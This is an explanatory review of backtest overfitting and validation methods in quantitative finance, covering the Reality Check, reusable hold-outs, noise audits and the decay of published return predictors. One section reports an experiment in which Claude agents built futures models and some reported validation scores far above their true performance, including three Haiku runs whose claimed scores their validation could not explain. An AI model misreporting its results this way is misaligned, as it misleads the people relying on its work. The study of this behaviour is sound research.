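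Adding bad strategies to the set being tested also distorts the results. It makes White's original test harder to pass, but it lowers the estimated probability of backtest overfitting because the winner can easily beat a median lowered by them. An analyst who wants a flattering number could therefore choose the second method and add more bad strategies.

Trials are rarely independent. In the monthly trading-rule search, buying on the eleventh business day and holding for four days gives nearly the same trades as holding for five. If all 8,800 combinations had been independent, the expected best Sharpe ratio over four years would have been about 1.9. The actual best, 1.27, is what about 100 independent trials would produce. One random series isn't enough to estimate the effective number of trials precisely, but using all 8,800 would clearly overstate the best Sharpe ratio expected from chance.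 Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate sources of variation the series contain. The Reality Check handles correlation without such an estimate, which is probably its biggest advantage over the deflated Sharpe ratio.

Other people's trials are harder to count. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White) re-examined a study of 26 trading rules, all of which had beaten cash on the Dow Jones index between 1897 and 1986. The study did not involve a search through other rules, but investors had been trying rules for decades, and textbooks and newspapers passed on the ones that happened to work. The 26 rules could therefore be the survivors of a large, unrecorded search.

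Sullivan and colleagues reconstructed that search as best they could, using 7,846 rules from earlier studies and trading manuals. The best rule still beat the benchmark over 1897–1986 after the Reality Check. Over the next ten years, the best rule had a p-value of nearly 12%, which is weak evidence. The rules may have stopped working, or the list may have missed part of the original search. Ten years is also a short time for any rule to stand out among 7,846.

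### Ways to protect a hold-out

An analyst can limit what each look at the hold-out reveals, instead of correcting for repeated looks afterwards. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a reusable hold-out, which the analyst never sees directly. The analyst asks a program for statistics, such as a strategy's average daily profit, and the program calculates each one on both the training data and the hold-out. If the two values differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, the program returns the training value. If they differ by more, it returns the hold-out value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget for such answers. When the budget runs out, the analyst can't use the hold-out again.

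With a reusable hold-out, an analyst who isn't overfitting can ask a very large number of questions, because most answers reveal almost nothing about the hold-out data. In one demonstration on 10,000 examples with labels decided by coin flips, repeated use of an ordinary hold-out produced a classifier that appeared more than 60% accurate, while the reusable hold-out correctly showed about 50%.

The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden data. An entrant can climb an ordinary leaderboard by submitting random guesses, keeping those that score above average and combining them by majority vote, much as the analyst combined ten lucky trading rules. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the previous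 best again and can't tell which guesses were slightly lucky.

Both methods suit large datasets of independent examples, which finance seldom has. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's guaranteed error is roughly proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With ten submissions and 500 trading days, this bound is about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. A useful model might predict the direction of returns correctly 52% of the time instead of 50%, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful here, although the method may do better in practice than in the worst case. The reusable hold-out has a similar weakness. The Sharpe ratio over a two-year hold-out has a standard error of 0.71, so the threshold would have to be about that large. The method would then often report a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 for a strategy that scored 0.7 in training but has no signal.

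Waiting for new data is more reliable. Nobody could have tuned Leinweber and Sisk's strategy to the six months that followed their conference talk. But waiting for enough data takes a long time. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over six months is 1.41, so six months of results can reveal a disastrous strategy but can't confirm a good one.

New data also don't help if the researcher hides the failures. Both White and Bailey et al. describe an old scam in which an adviser sends stock forecasts to 10,240 people, telling half that a share will rise and half that it will fall. Each month the adviser repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row, all made in advance. A fund company creates a milder version of this record when it launches many funds and closes the poor performers. Leinweber and Sisk's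 public announcement therefore mattered as well as the wait, because everyone knew which strategy they had to report on.

### What the researcher already knows

Anyone who knows market history already knows something about a historical hold-out, even if nobody has tested a model on it. Suppose a researcher in 2026 sets aside 2020–2022. The researcher remembers that share prices crashed in early 2020 and recovered within months, and that rising inflation and interest rates hurt both shares and bonds in 2022. A rule that buys back quickly after a crash and a predictor based on inflation will then seem sensible, and the researcher may sincerely believe that economic theory suggested both.

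Remembering a single fact about the hold-out period can greatly inflate a test result. For example, favouring cheap shares over expensive ones and doing the reverse might both have an expected return of zero. A researcher who remembers which of the two did better over a three-year hold-out, and builds that one, will get an average Sharpe ratio of 0.46 on that hold-out before costs, which is higher than the long-run figure for American stocks.

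None of the corrections can account for this, because the researcher never ran the rejected strategy and so has no test to record. Sealing the hold-out data doesn't help either, since the information came from newspapers and experience. Koshiyama and Firoozye ask whether it is possible to have no knowledge of the relevant financial history. For professional investors it almost certainly isn't, though they know less about some data than others. Most remember how the stock market did in 2008, but few could say which of two obscure accounting ratios predicted returns better that year.

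## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Simulated prices remove the problem of hindsight, because nobody already knows the history of a newly simulated market. They also remove a larger problem, which is that nobody knows a strategy's true Sharpe ratio with real prices, so nobody can check whether a test was right to accept or reject it. In a simulated market, the researcher sets the strength of the signal and can generate another thousand years of prices if the first ten are inconclusive.

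Bailey and colleagues put a small experiment of this kind online. Their tool optimises a strategy on one random walk and then runs it on another, where the strategy usually does poorly.

A simulated market contains only what someone programmed into it. Researchers can avoid this limitation by hiding several years of real prices, letting others build and test models without them, and then checking the models on the hidden years. But there is only one set of hidden years, and even four years of returns give a noisy estimate of how good a model is.

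### Comparing validation methods in a simulated market

Hamid Arian, Daniel Norouzi Mobarekeh and Luis Seco (2024), in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, compared four validation methods on simulated prices with randomly changing volatility, sudden jumps, short bursts in one direction and switches between market regimes. They found that combinatorial purged cross-validation, which holds out several blocks at a time and joins the forecasts into many paths, clearly beat ordinary cross-validation, purged cross-validation and especially walk-forward testing.

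How much this result means depends on how they measured success. One measure was the probability of backtest overfitting, Bailey and colleagues' estimate of how often the best strategy on half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. The other was the test statistic of the deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the best strategy with the best of many worthless ones. Neither measures how close a backtested Sharpe ratio is to the true one, although that is easy to check in a simulation.

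A leaky method could do well on both the estimated probability of overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio. If a leak raises the score of the most flexible model in every period, that model will score highest on both halves of the data, so the estimated probability of overfitting will be low. Its deflated Sharpe ratio will be high because its Sharpe ratio is high. Arian and colleagues found that ordinary and purged cross-validation performed about equally well. Perhaps overlapping labels leaked very little information in their market, or perhaps the measures can't detect such a leak.

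Methods that test on more data also have an advantage, because the deflated Sharpe statistic grows with the square root of the number of returns. If a walk-forward test uses the first 40% of the sample only for training, its record is 60% as long, and the same advantage in Sharpe ratio gives a statistic 23% smaller. This is a real disadvantage of walk-forward testing, but it isn't a form of overfitting.

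Using many paths can also make a result look more certain than it is, because the paths all cover the same dates. Suppose that over six years, market luck gives the measured Sharpe ratio a standard error of 0.41, and the choice of training data adds an independent error of 0.2. A single path then has a standard error of 0.45, and averaging five paths reduces it only to about 0.42. An analyst who judged the uncertainty from the spread between paths would estimate it at 0.2.

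The simulated market is probably also too favourable to training on later data. Its regimes follow fixed rules and keep returning, so data from after the test period describe the same market as data from before it. No simulated traders compete patterns away. In a real market where patterns fade, cross-validation tends to overstate future performance by more than walk-forward testing does, but this can't be observed in a simulation where patterns don't fade. Arian and colleagues' ranking is better evidence about how to compare model settings in a stable market than about how to forecast a strategy's profits.

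### Running a whole workflow on noise

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, by Sotirios Nikolopoulos, tests a researcher's workflow, meaning every step from raw data to final trades, on simulated returns that contain no exploitable pattern. The researcher runs the workflow unchanged, and if it still produces significant walk-forward profits, the workflow is faulty.

Nikolopoulos uses five kinds of simulated returns, all with an average of zero:

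- Independent, normally distributed returns with a volatility of 20% a year.
- Returns that switch between 10% and 30% volatility, with a 98% chance each day of staying in the same state.
- Returns with volatility clustering, in which large moves tend to follow large moves.
- Returns that combine a common market factor with independent noise, to catch workflows that mistake exposure to the factor for skill.
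- Returns with a bid-ask bounce. Recorded prices jump between the price at which dealers buy and the higher price at which they sell, so a fall tends to follow a rise even when the asset's value hasn't changed.

The workflow fails if its walk-forward t-statistic is above the 99th percentile for any of the five, so a sound workflow should have at most about a 5% chance of failing the audit. As written, the rule can miss a leak, because the percentile comes from the workflow's own runs on the simulated data and a leak would raise it. The paper's worked examples avoid this by taking the threshold from a strategy that trades at random.

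Nikolopoulos ran six strategies 1,000 times each in four of the environments. The table shows how often four of them had a t-statistic beyond ±1.96, which should happen about 5% of the time by chance:

| Strategy | Noise, in-sample | Noise, walk-forward | Bounce, in-sample | Bounce, walk-forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trades at random | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Picks the best of 100 random predictors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 6.3% |
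| Bets against yesterday's move | 5.6% | 4.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Sees tomorrow's return | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The walk-forward test handled selection well. The best of 100 random predictors was almost always significant in-sample, but only 5.5% of these winners were significant on later data. The test never caught the strategy that could see tomorrow's return. An analyst might believe such a record on real prices, but would know that it came from a leak if the data were pure noise.

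Researchers can run as many simulations as they like, so they can also find leaks far too small to notice in one history. Suppose a leak adds 0.2 to the Sharpe ratio. Over a four-year walk-forward test, it adds 0.4 to the expected t-statistic, which is too little to distinguish from noise in a single test. The average t-statistic over 1,000 simulations has a standard error of about 0.03, so the leak would be obvious. Counting significant results is less sensitive, since the leak would raise their share only from 5% to about 7%.

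The results for the bet against yesterday's move are harder to interpret. In the bounce environment, consecutive returns have a correlation of −0.4, so the strategy found a real pattern in the recorded prices. A trader couldn't earn the simulated profits, because someone who buys at the dealers' selling price and sells at their buying price pays the difference. Nikolopoulos classifies this as a severe methodological error. That seems harsh, because the daily returns of heavily traded shares have a much weaker correlation. Failing this part of the audit shows that a workflow would exploit a bounce if there were one, but not that its profits on real data came from a bounce.

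The audit also can't find faults in the real data, because it replaces those data with simulated returns. A share list that leaves out bankrupt companies, or economic statistics that an agency later revised, would not affect the audit's result.

Simulated noise can also help explain a model's behaviour on real data. Nikolopoulos trained a neural network to predict the direction of an S&P 500 fund and tested it on data from after 2015. It took positions on 69% of days in calm markets and 89% in volatile ones. The same workflow, run on 30 simulated histories with no predictable returns, traded on 69% of calm days and 79% of volatile ones. In volatile markets the inputs take more extreme values, which pushes more forecasts past the fixed threshold for trading, so more frequent trading is not by itself evidence that the network can spot opportunities in those markets. On the real data, the network's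 return was only 0.39 percentage points a year higher than the return from holding the fund, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

### A measure of inflation

To measure how much selection has inflated a backtest, Nikolopoulos subtracts the winner's walk-forward t-statistic from its in-sample one, ignoring the signs of both:

$$\Delta Z = |Z_{IS}| - |Z_{WF}|$$

On pure noise, the average gap between in-sample and walk-forward results was 0.04 with one strategy, 1.09 with the best of ten, 1.97 with the best of 100 and 2.68 with the best of 1,000. All of the growth came from the in-sample part, while the walk-forward part stayed near 0.8, the average size of a t-statistic for a worthless strategy. A researcher can simulate the gap for a particular workflow and treat a real gap above the 99th percentile of the simulated gaps as a warning.

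Comparing the absolute values of the t-statistics is a mistake. A strategy with a t-statistic of 3 in-sample and −3 on later data would have a gap of zero, the best possible result, even though it lost money on the later data about as reliably as it had made money in-sample. Keeping the signs would give a gap of 6.

The gap also depends on the lengths of the two periods. The strategy that uses tomorrow's return involves no selection, but its t-statistics on noise averaged 51.7 in-sample and 42.4 in the walk-forward test, a gap of 9.3. Their ratio, 1.22, is what we would expect if 60% of the data are in-sample and 40% are for testing, because a steady strategy's t-statistic grows with the square root of the length of the record. A strong, real signal would produce a large gap for the same reason. Converting each t-statistic back into a Sharpe ratio, by dividing it by the square root of its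 number of years, would solve this problem.

### Counting the trials of a flexible model

Corrections for repeated testing need the effective number of independent trials, and Nikolopoulos tests a common way of estimating it. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the results of strategies $i$ and $j$, the estimate for $K$ strategies is

$$K_{eff} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}.$$

The estimated number of independent strategies equals $K$ when the strategies are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The estimate also works well for several groups of identical strategies. With 500 worthless strategies in about 50 such groups, it was 52, and the best t-statistic averaged 2.54, close to the 2.57 that theory predicts for 52 independent strategies.

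The estimate is much less accurate when strategies are similar but not identical. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, $K_{eff}$ can't exceed $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6, however many strategies there are. The average best t-statistic should then be 1.01 in theory, but it was 2.07 in the simulation with 500 strategies.

The reason is that each strategy's result has a shared part, with 80% of the variance, and an individual part, with 20%. The shared part is the same for all 500 strategies, so picking the best strategy doesn't change it, and its average size is $\sqrt{0.8} \times 0.80$, or 0.71. The individual part is a separate draw for each strategy. The best of 500 standard normal draws averages about 3.04, and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.2}$ gives 1.36. The two parts add up to 2.07.

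Tuning one flexible model produces many strategies, one for each setting. Nikolopoulos tested 400 settings of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on simulated returns with no signal. The estimated number of independent trials was 2.9, but the best in-sample t-statistic averaged 2.56, about what the best of 50 independent strategies would average. A deflated Sharpe ratio calculated with three trials would therefore correct far too little for this search. The best in-sample strategy was significant in 88% of simulations, but in only 4.7% of walk-forward tests. With 400 settings of a simpler linear model, the best strategy was significant in-sample in 36% of simulations.

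Trading only on strong forecasts adds to the problem. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 sets of forecasts that had a correlation of 0.9 with one another. The best t-statistic averaged 1.82 when strategies traded on every forecast, and 2.63 when they traded only on forecasts more than two standard deviations from zero. Two sets of forecasts can be close on most days but reach the threshold on different days, so their profits are less alike than their forecasts.

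### Real signals that the tests miss

A test that rejected everything would never accept a worthless strategy, so Nikolopoulos also simulated returns with a real signal. After an unusually large move, part of that move carries over to the next day. Each simulation had ten years of daily returns, with the first 60% for choosing a trading rule and the last four years for the walk-forward test. The table shows how often the result was significant:

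| Share of the move that carries over | After moves above 1 standard deviation | Above 2 | Above 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16% | 7% | 5% |
| 10% | 64% | 21% | 6% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 6% |

When 10% of every move above one standard deviation carries over, the signal explains only about 0.8% of the variance of daily returns, but a trader who knew the pattern exactly could earn a Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 before costs. The test still missed this signal 36% of the time. When only 5% carries over, the same trader could earn a Sharpe ratio of about 0.7 before costs, and the test missed the signal 84% of the time.

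In the right-hand column, the test does little better than chance at any strength. Moves above three standard deviations occur on about three days in four years, which is too few to show much. Strategies that depend on rare events, such as crashes, have the same problem with real data, so a significant walk-forward result is almost impossible for them to achieve.

*How hard is it to pick the right model?* found a similar weakness in the model confidence set, a statistical procedure that repeatedly removes candidate models that are significantly worse than the others, until no significant differences remain. On a simple trading problem, the procedure needed a very high signal-to-noise ratio to be useful, and testing many models made it unreliable.

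### AI agents that chose their own validation

The clearest measurement of the harm done by bad validation uses real prices. Bencsik and colleagues, who run Everesteer, a platform where AI agents compete to predict markets, gave agents a dataset of futures contracts and checked the agents' own validation scores against later years. They hid the contract names and dates so that a language model couldn't use market history from its training data.

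Each row of the data describes one contract on one day, with 178 features. The main label ranks the contracts by their volatility-adjusted return over the next 20 days. The agents received labels for a training history of about 25 years. A practice year followed after a gap of 41 trading days, and four test years followed after a further gap of 88 trading days. The agents never saw labels for the practice year or the test years.

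In the first experiment, the agents were four of Anthropic's Claude models. Bencsik and colleagues wrote ten prompts that gave increasing freedom, from a fully specified recipe to "train a model which scores high", and ran each prompt five times with each Claude model. Of the 200 runs, 184 produced valid predictions. (Fifteen of the failures came from the smallest model, Haiku 4.5, which wrote row numbers where it should have written identifiers.) The score was the average daily IC over the four test years. The table shows the main results:

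| Claude model | Valid runs | Runs that overstated their IC by more than 0.2 | Median IC, practice year | Median IC, four test years, three freest prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 50 | 0 | −0.052 | 0.134 |
| Opus 5.5 | 49 | 5 | −0.053 | 0.124 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 18 | −0.087 | 0.116 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 16 | −0.085 | 0.108 |

Most prompts let the agent choose the validation method, so the experiment showed which methods agents choose and how accurate the resulting scores are.

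### The size of the leak

Agents reported a validation score in 162 of the valid runs. In 28 of these, the agent validated on randomly chosen days, and 26 of the 28 scores were more than 0.2 too high. Most models in the study had a true IC between 0.10 and 0.13, so these agents typically reported about three times the true IC. The leak from overlapping labels caused these inflated scores.

The largest overstatements came from a prompt that asked for LightGBM, another decision-tree method, trained for ranking. The median overstatement was 0.40 for Sonnet and 0.45 for Haiku, whose models scored about 0.06 in the test years. Opus and Fable mostly avoided validating on random days, and their median errors were −0.004 and +0.009. Their models also scored nearly twice as well, at 0.115 and 0.107. Leaky validation may have contributed to this difference, since it favours settings that help a model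 memorise neighbouring days. The experiment can't confirm this, because Opus and Fable may simply be better at building models.

In 115 runs, the agent trained on earlier days and validated on later ones. The median error was −0.009, so the typical agent slightly understated its model's score. In 59 of these runs the agent had also tuned the model on the validation data, which should inflate the score, but no agent overstated it by more than 0.037. Tuning on a long validation period seems to have inflated scores far less than validating on random days. In three exceptions, all Haiku runs, the agent claimed a score that its description of the validation couldn't explain.

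One of the ten prompts specified ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, and validation on consecutive blocks of days with a gap around each. None of the 20 runs with this prompt overstated its IC by more than 0.049. The gap probably explains much of this result, but the choice of model must also have helped, because a linear model is less able than decision trees to memorize individual days.

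The agents chose their own validation methods, so this wasn't a randomised comparison. Sonnet used random days in 18 of its 35 runs on the third to ninth prompts, Opus in 5 and Fable in none, so some of the difference in accuracy between the methods could come from the Claude models. But differences between the models can hardly explain an error of more than 0.2 in 26 cases out of 28, especially since a simple calculation with overlapping labels predicts an error of this kind. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the leak themselves and changed to a split that kept neighbouring days together.

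Testing on randomly chosen days is not always this harmful. When Nikolopoulos used a linear model to predict the next day's volatility of an S&P 500 fund, random cross-validation gave an R² of 0.212 and a walk-forward test gave 0.211. Each label covered one day, so the labels didn't overlap, and the inputs were mostly past values of the series. Bergmeir and colleagues had shown that ordinary cross-validation is valid under similar conditions.

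Splitting the data in time order doesn't prevent other kinds of leaks. One Haiku agent used the dataset's 14 secondary labels as features. These labels contain information about future returns and were blank in the test data, as they would be for a real trader. The agent reported a validation IC of 0.87, but its model scored 0.017 on the test data.

### A clean practice year that pointed the wrong way

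The practice year came after the training data, with a gap between them, and in the first experiment the agents didn't see their practice scores. Yet 96% of the valid runs had a negative IC in the practice year, and 98% had a positive IC in each of the next four years.

A careful analyst would expect an overfitted model to have a negative score. Anyone who had used the practice year as a final hold-out test would have rejected nearly all of these models just before four good years.

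If the study had stopped after the practice year, validation in time order would also have looked very inaccurate. The agents that used it typically reported an IC of about 0.11, but the IC in the practice year was about −0.05 for Opus and Fable. That error of 0.16 is not much smaller than the errors from validation on random days. Validation on a long history seems to have estimated the models' long-run average IC well, but it did not predict the next year's result.

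It is hard to tell whether the practice year was bad luck or a temporary change in the market, because the year contains only about twelve separate 20-day periods. If the IC varied between such periods with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over a year would have a standard error of 0.09, and the practice year would be almost two standard errors below normal. Such a year would be unusual, but most people who follow markets for long enough will see one. The agreement among the runs doesn't settle the question, because the models had learned similar patterns from the same history and so failed together.

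### Betting on the practice year

In further experiments on Everesteer's platform, 128 agents could see their scores for the practice year and had to bet on their models. Each agent started with ten virtual dollars and decided how much to stake on each model in each of the four test years. It gained or lost the stake multiplied by the model's score, which lies between −1 and 1. The score combines the accuracy of the forecasts with what they add to Everesteer's benchmark model and to a simple average of some core features.

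Over 361 models in three of these experiments, practice scores and average test scores had a correlation of −0.62. An agent that chose the model with the best practice score would tend to get one of the worst for the years ahead. A simple explanation is that the models shared one pattern to different degrees. Let $b_m$ measure how strongly model $m$ follows the pattern from the training history, and let $g_y$ measure how well that pattern works in year $y$. The model's score is then roughly

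$$s_{m,y} = b_m\,g_y + \text{noise}.$$

If $g_y$ is negative in the practice year and positive afterwards, the models that learned the pattern best rank last in the practice year and first later. A hackathon in New York, where people ran their own agents on the same data, provides some evidence for this. One agent submitted single features to see how well each worked. The features' performance in the first test year had a correlation of 0.46 with their performance in the training history and 0.00 with that in the practice year.

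Eight agents reversed their predictions and bet on the contracts that their models ranked lowest. Five did this even though their own validation on the training history had given a positive score. At least one copied a reversed entry that another agent had topped the practice leaderboard with. Of the 25 stakes on reversed predictions, 24 lost money, compared with 16 of the other 714.

Reversing a model's predictions reverses the sign of its score, so these losses follow almost automatically from the models' success in the test years. They are better evidence about how agents make decisions. An agent with 25 years of history at an IC of about 0.11 and one practice year at −0.05 could have averaged the two, weighted by length, which gives 0.104. Reversing the predictions makes sense only if the practice year marked a lasting change, and one year is very little evidence for that.

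The same thing happened at the New York hackathon. In the first round, the five agents that Bencsik and colleagues identified as betting on reversed predictions each lost 10% to 34%, and the six that bet on unreversed predictions each gained 12% to 22%. One agent later calculated that it would have finished up 80% instead of 5% if it hadn't reversed its models' predictions in that round. The hackathon confirms that agents run by other people make this mistake, but it adds no new evidence about markets because it used the same data.

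### What the betting returns measured

No agent in the platform experiments beat the benchmark, which returned 28.2% in the first four experiments. Agents given the same prompts returned an average of 20.2% with Opus 5.5, 11.1% with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 2.2% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In New York the benchmark returned 94.6%, the median participant 33.0% and the best 75.6%.

These returns depend on much more than forecasting. Half of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never placed a stake, so their return was zero. Of the 9.1-percentage-point gap between Opus and Kimi, 3.6 points came from missed rounds, 3.0 from model quality and 2.5 from staking. A live trading record mixes these effects in the same way, and a fund with a good model can underperform because someone failed to run it.

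Results also varied between agents that had the same model and the same prompt. Opus agents that built LightGBM models returned 17.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Those that used a much simpler method, averaging selected features after giving each a plus or minus sign, returned 22.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. On seven of the ten prompts in the first experiment, the choice of Claude model explained less than half of the variation in scores. Someone who runs an agent several times and reports the best result is therefore selecting from many trials, even if the prompt stays the same.

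### One history and many agents

Bencsik and colleagues chose all their analyses after seeing the results, so they call them exploratory. Of their 27 significance tests, 14 had a p-value below 0.05, and 7 of those remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Those 7 include the link between practice and later scores and the losses on reversed predictions. The researchers also built the benchmark that no agent beat, which gives them an interest in that result. The finding about random days benefits the company less, and it agrees with theory.

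Correcting for 27 tests doesn't address the larger limitation, which is that every run used the same market history. The p-value for the correlation of −0.62 treats the 361 models as separate pieces of evidence, but they all went through the same practice year. For $n$ agents whose results have an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent agents is

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

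In the experiment that gave agents the most freedom, eight Opus agents had an average correlation of 0.81, so together they provided about as much information as 1.2 independent agents. Running a thousand more would measure Opus's behaviour more precisely but would add almost no information about how often a practice year is misleading.

The two main findings therefore deserve different amounts of confidence. The leak from random days comes from overlapping labels and should appear in any market with 20-day labels, slow features and a flexible model. The misleading practice year is a single event. The models did badly in one of the five years studied after the training data. If years were independent, that result would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true frequency of bad years from under 1% to about 72%.

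## Published return predictors after their original samples

The futures experiment covered five later years of one dataset. Academic finance provides a much longer, unplanned experiment. Researchers have published hundreds of return predictors since the 1970s, and each year adds returns that the researchers could not have seen when they wrote. Some predictors forecast whether the stock market will beat cash, and others forecast which shares will beat the rest.

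### Predictors of the whole market

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium, which is the return on the S&P 500 above a short-term interest rate. Their data ended in 2005 and in some cases began in 1872. For each predictor they ran a walk-forward test with an expanding window, usually starting 20 years after the data began, and compared the forecasts with the historical average. The table shows some of their annual results, with R² adjusted for the number of coefficients:

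| Predictor | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², all years | Out-of-sample R², 1976–2005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net share issuance | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
| Shares as a proportion of new securities | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

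A regression on nearly all the predictors at once had an in-sample R² of 13.8%, the highest of any ordinary regression, but an out-of-sample R² of −139%.

Welch and Goyal wanted a predictor to be significant in-sample, to forecast reasonably well out of sample, not to depend on a few unusual years for its success, and to have worked in the last three decades. None of the annual predictors met all four conditions, and most met none. The proportion of shares in new securities came closest, but its out-of-sample success came from the 1973–1975 oil shock.

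Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson built a predictor from consumption, wealth and income. They estimated its coefficients on the full sample, so its forecasts relied on data from after the dates they were meant to be made. With those coefficients, its out-of-sample R² was 16.8%. When Welch and Goyal re-estimated the coefficients at each date using only earlier data, the R² fell to −4.3%.

Out-of-sample tests often miss real predictors, so a list of failures could simply reflect low statistical power. Welch and Goyal's best evidence against this explanation is that the forecasts did well early on and badly later. Estimation error would have produced the opposite pattern, because the models had the least data to learn from at the start. This suggests that the relationships changed or were never real. For valuation ratios, though, much of the failure came from the boom of the late 1990s, when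 high prices led the models to forecast poor returns several years too soon.

### Restrictions from economic theory

Campbell and Thompson replied that no sensible investor would have followed these regressions blindly. In the early 1930s, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the regression forecast that they would do worse than cash because it had estimated a negative coefficient from limited data. When Campbell and Thompson set wrong-signed coefficients and negative forecasts to zero, eight of their 12 monthly predictors beat the historical average, up from five. The out-of-sample R² of the eight ranged from 0.08% to 0.55%.

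They also tried forecasts that need no regression at all. In a steady state, the return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate, and growth equals the share of earnings that companies keep multiplied by their return on equity:

$$\hat R = \frac{D}{P} + \left(1 - \frac{D}{E}\right) \times ROE$$

If the dividend yield is 3%, companies pay out half their earnings and the return on equity is 8%, the forecast is 7%. No part of this formula is fitted to past returns, so it avoids most of the estimation error. Forecasts of this type, including simpler ones that used a valuation ratio directly, had monthly out-of-sample R² values between 0.24% and 0.97%. The theory is too simple to be true, but Campbell and Thompson point out that a false restriction can still improve forecasts if it removes more noise than it adds bias.

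In recent decades, the restrictions protected investors better than they predicted returns. An investor who used the unrestricted dividend-price regression each month from 1980 to 2005 would have been worse off than one who used the historical average, by the equivalent of 3.7% a year. Limiting the coefficients reduced the loss to 0.2%. But the regression-free forecasts had R² values between −0.54% and 0.16% in that period, which is hard to distinguish from no predictability.

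Welch and Goyal applied the two sign restrictions to 18 monthly models. Eleven were significant in-sample, but seven of those had a negative adjusted out-of-sample R². One of the other four, the dividend-price ratio, would have left a moderately risk-averse investor slightly worse off.

The restrictions may also reflect hindsight. Campbell and Thompson took the expected sign of each coefficient from the full sample. This probably did little harm for valuation ratios, since value investors had favoured cheap shares since at least the 1930s, but an investor in 1940 had less reason to know whether higher interest rates should predict higher or lower returns. Ruling out negative forecasts helped most in the 1980s and 1990s, when many models forecast poor returns and the market rose sharply, as anyone writing in 2005 knew. The rule is reasonable, but the test can't show that investors would have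 adopted it in time.

Much smaller choices also affected the results. For the unrestricted dividend-price ratio at the annual horizon, Campbell and Thompson report an out-of-sample R² of 5.5%, and Welch and Goyal report −2.1%. Campbell and Thompson forecast simple returns, made overlapping forecasts every month and began scoring in 1927. Welch and Goyal forecast logarithmic returns once a year and began scoring earlier. Each choice is defensible, but together they reversed the conclusion about a well-known predictor.

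### Sixteen more years

Most of the out-of-sample years in this exchange had already passed when the researchers designed their tests, so data from after 2005 provide a fairer test of both papers. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, extended the data to the end of 2021 and added 29 newer variables to the original 17. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in sample, although the data included the periods in which researchers had discovered them. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well both in sample and out of sample.

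An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, gives results for each variable up to 2020. Five variables were significant both in-sample and out of sample in at least one version: the Treasury-bill rate, the investment-capital ratio, growth in consumer spending, and two measures based on company accruals and cash flows. The weakest of the five was significant only at the 10% level. At that level, four or five of 46 variables with no predictive power would be expected to be significant in-sample by chance, though fewer would also forecast well out of sample.

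The ranking of predictors changed a great deal in the longer data. The proportion of shares in new securities, the only annual predictor with significant out-of-sample results in 2005, had an out-of-sample R² of −0.3% in one annual version and −15.7% in the other. Such a decline is expected when a predictor is picked for having the best of many test scores. The investment-capital ratio, which had failed at the annual horizon in 2005 but looked promising over five years, had a quarterly R² of 2.3%. The strongest remaining predictor, accruals, had an annual R² of up to 16.7%. That would more than double an investor's average excess return, which is somewhat implausible by Campbell and Thompson's reasoning.

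Sixteen years is still a short test for signals this weak. The update is good evidence that the literature as a whole overstated predictability, but much weaker evidence against any one predictor.

### Predictors of individual shares

Predictors that rank shares against one another offer more evidence, because there are many of them and their profits are only weakly related. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 such predictors from 80 studies. For most of them, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the lowest. They followed each portfolio through its original sample (27 years on average), from the end of that sample to publication (almost five years), and from publication to 2013 (13 years).

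McLean and Pontiff found that the average predictor portfolio earned 0.58% a month in its original sample. Compared with each predictor's own in-sample record, monthly returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

The gap before publication is the clever part of the design. Let $b$ be the part of the original return that came from luck and selection. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the returns lost to investors who traded on the predictor before and after publication. Then

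$$b + a_1 = 0.150, \qquad b + a_2 = 0.337.$$

The part of the return due to luck, $b$, disappears as soon as the original sample ends, so it appears in both equations. If some investors already knew about the predictor before publication, $a_1$ is positive and $b$ is at most 0.150, or 26% of the original return. Informed trading after publication must then account for at least the remaining 0.187 points, or 32% of the original return.

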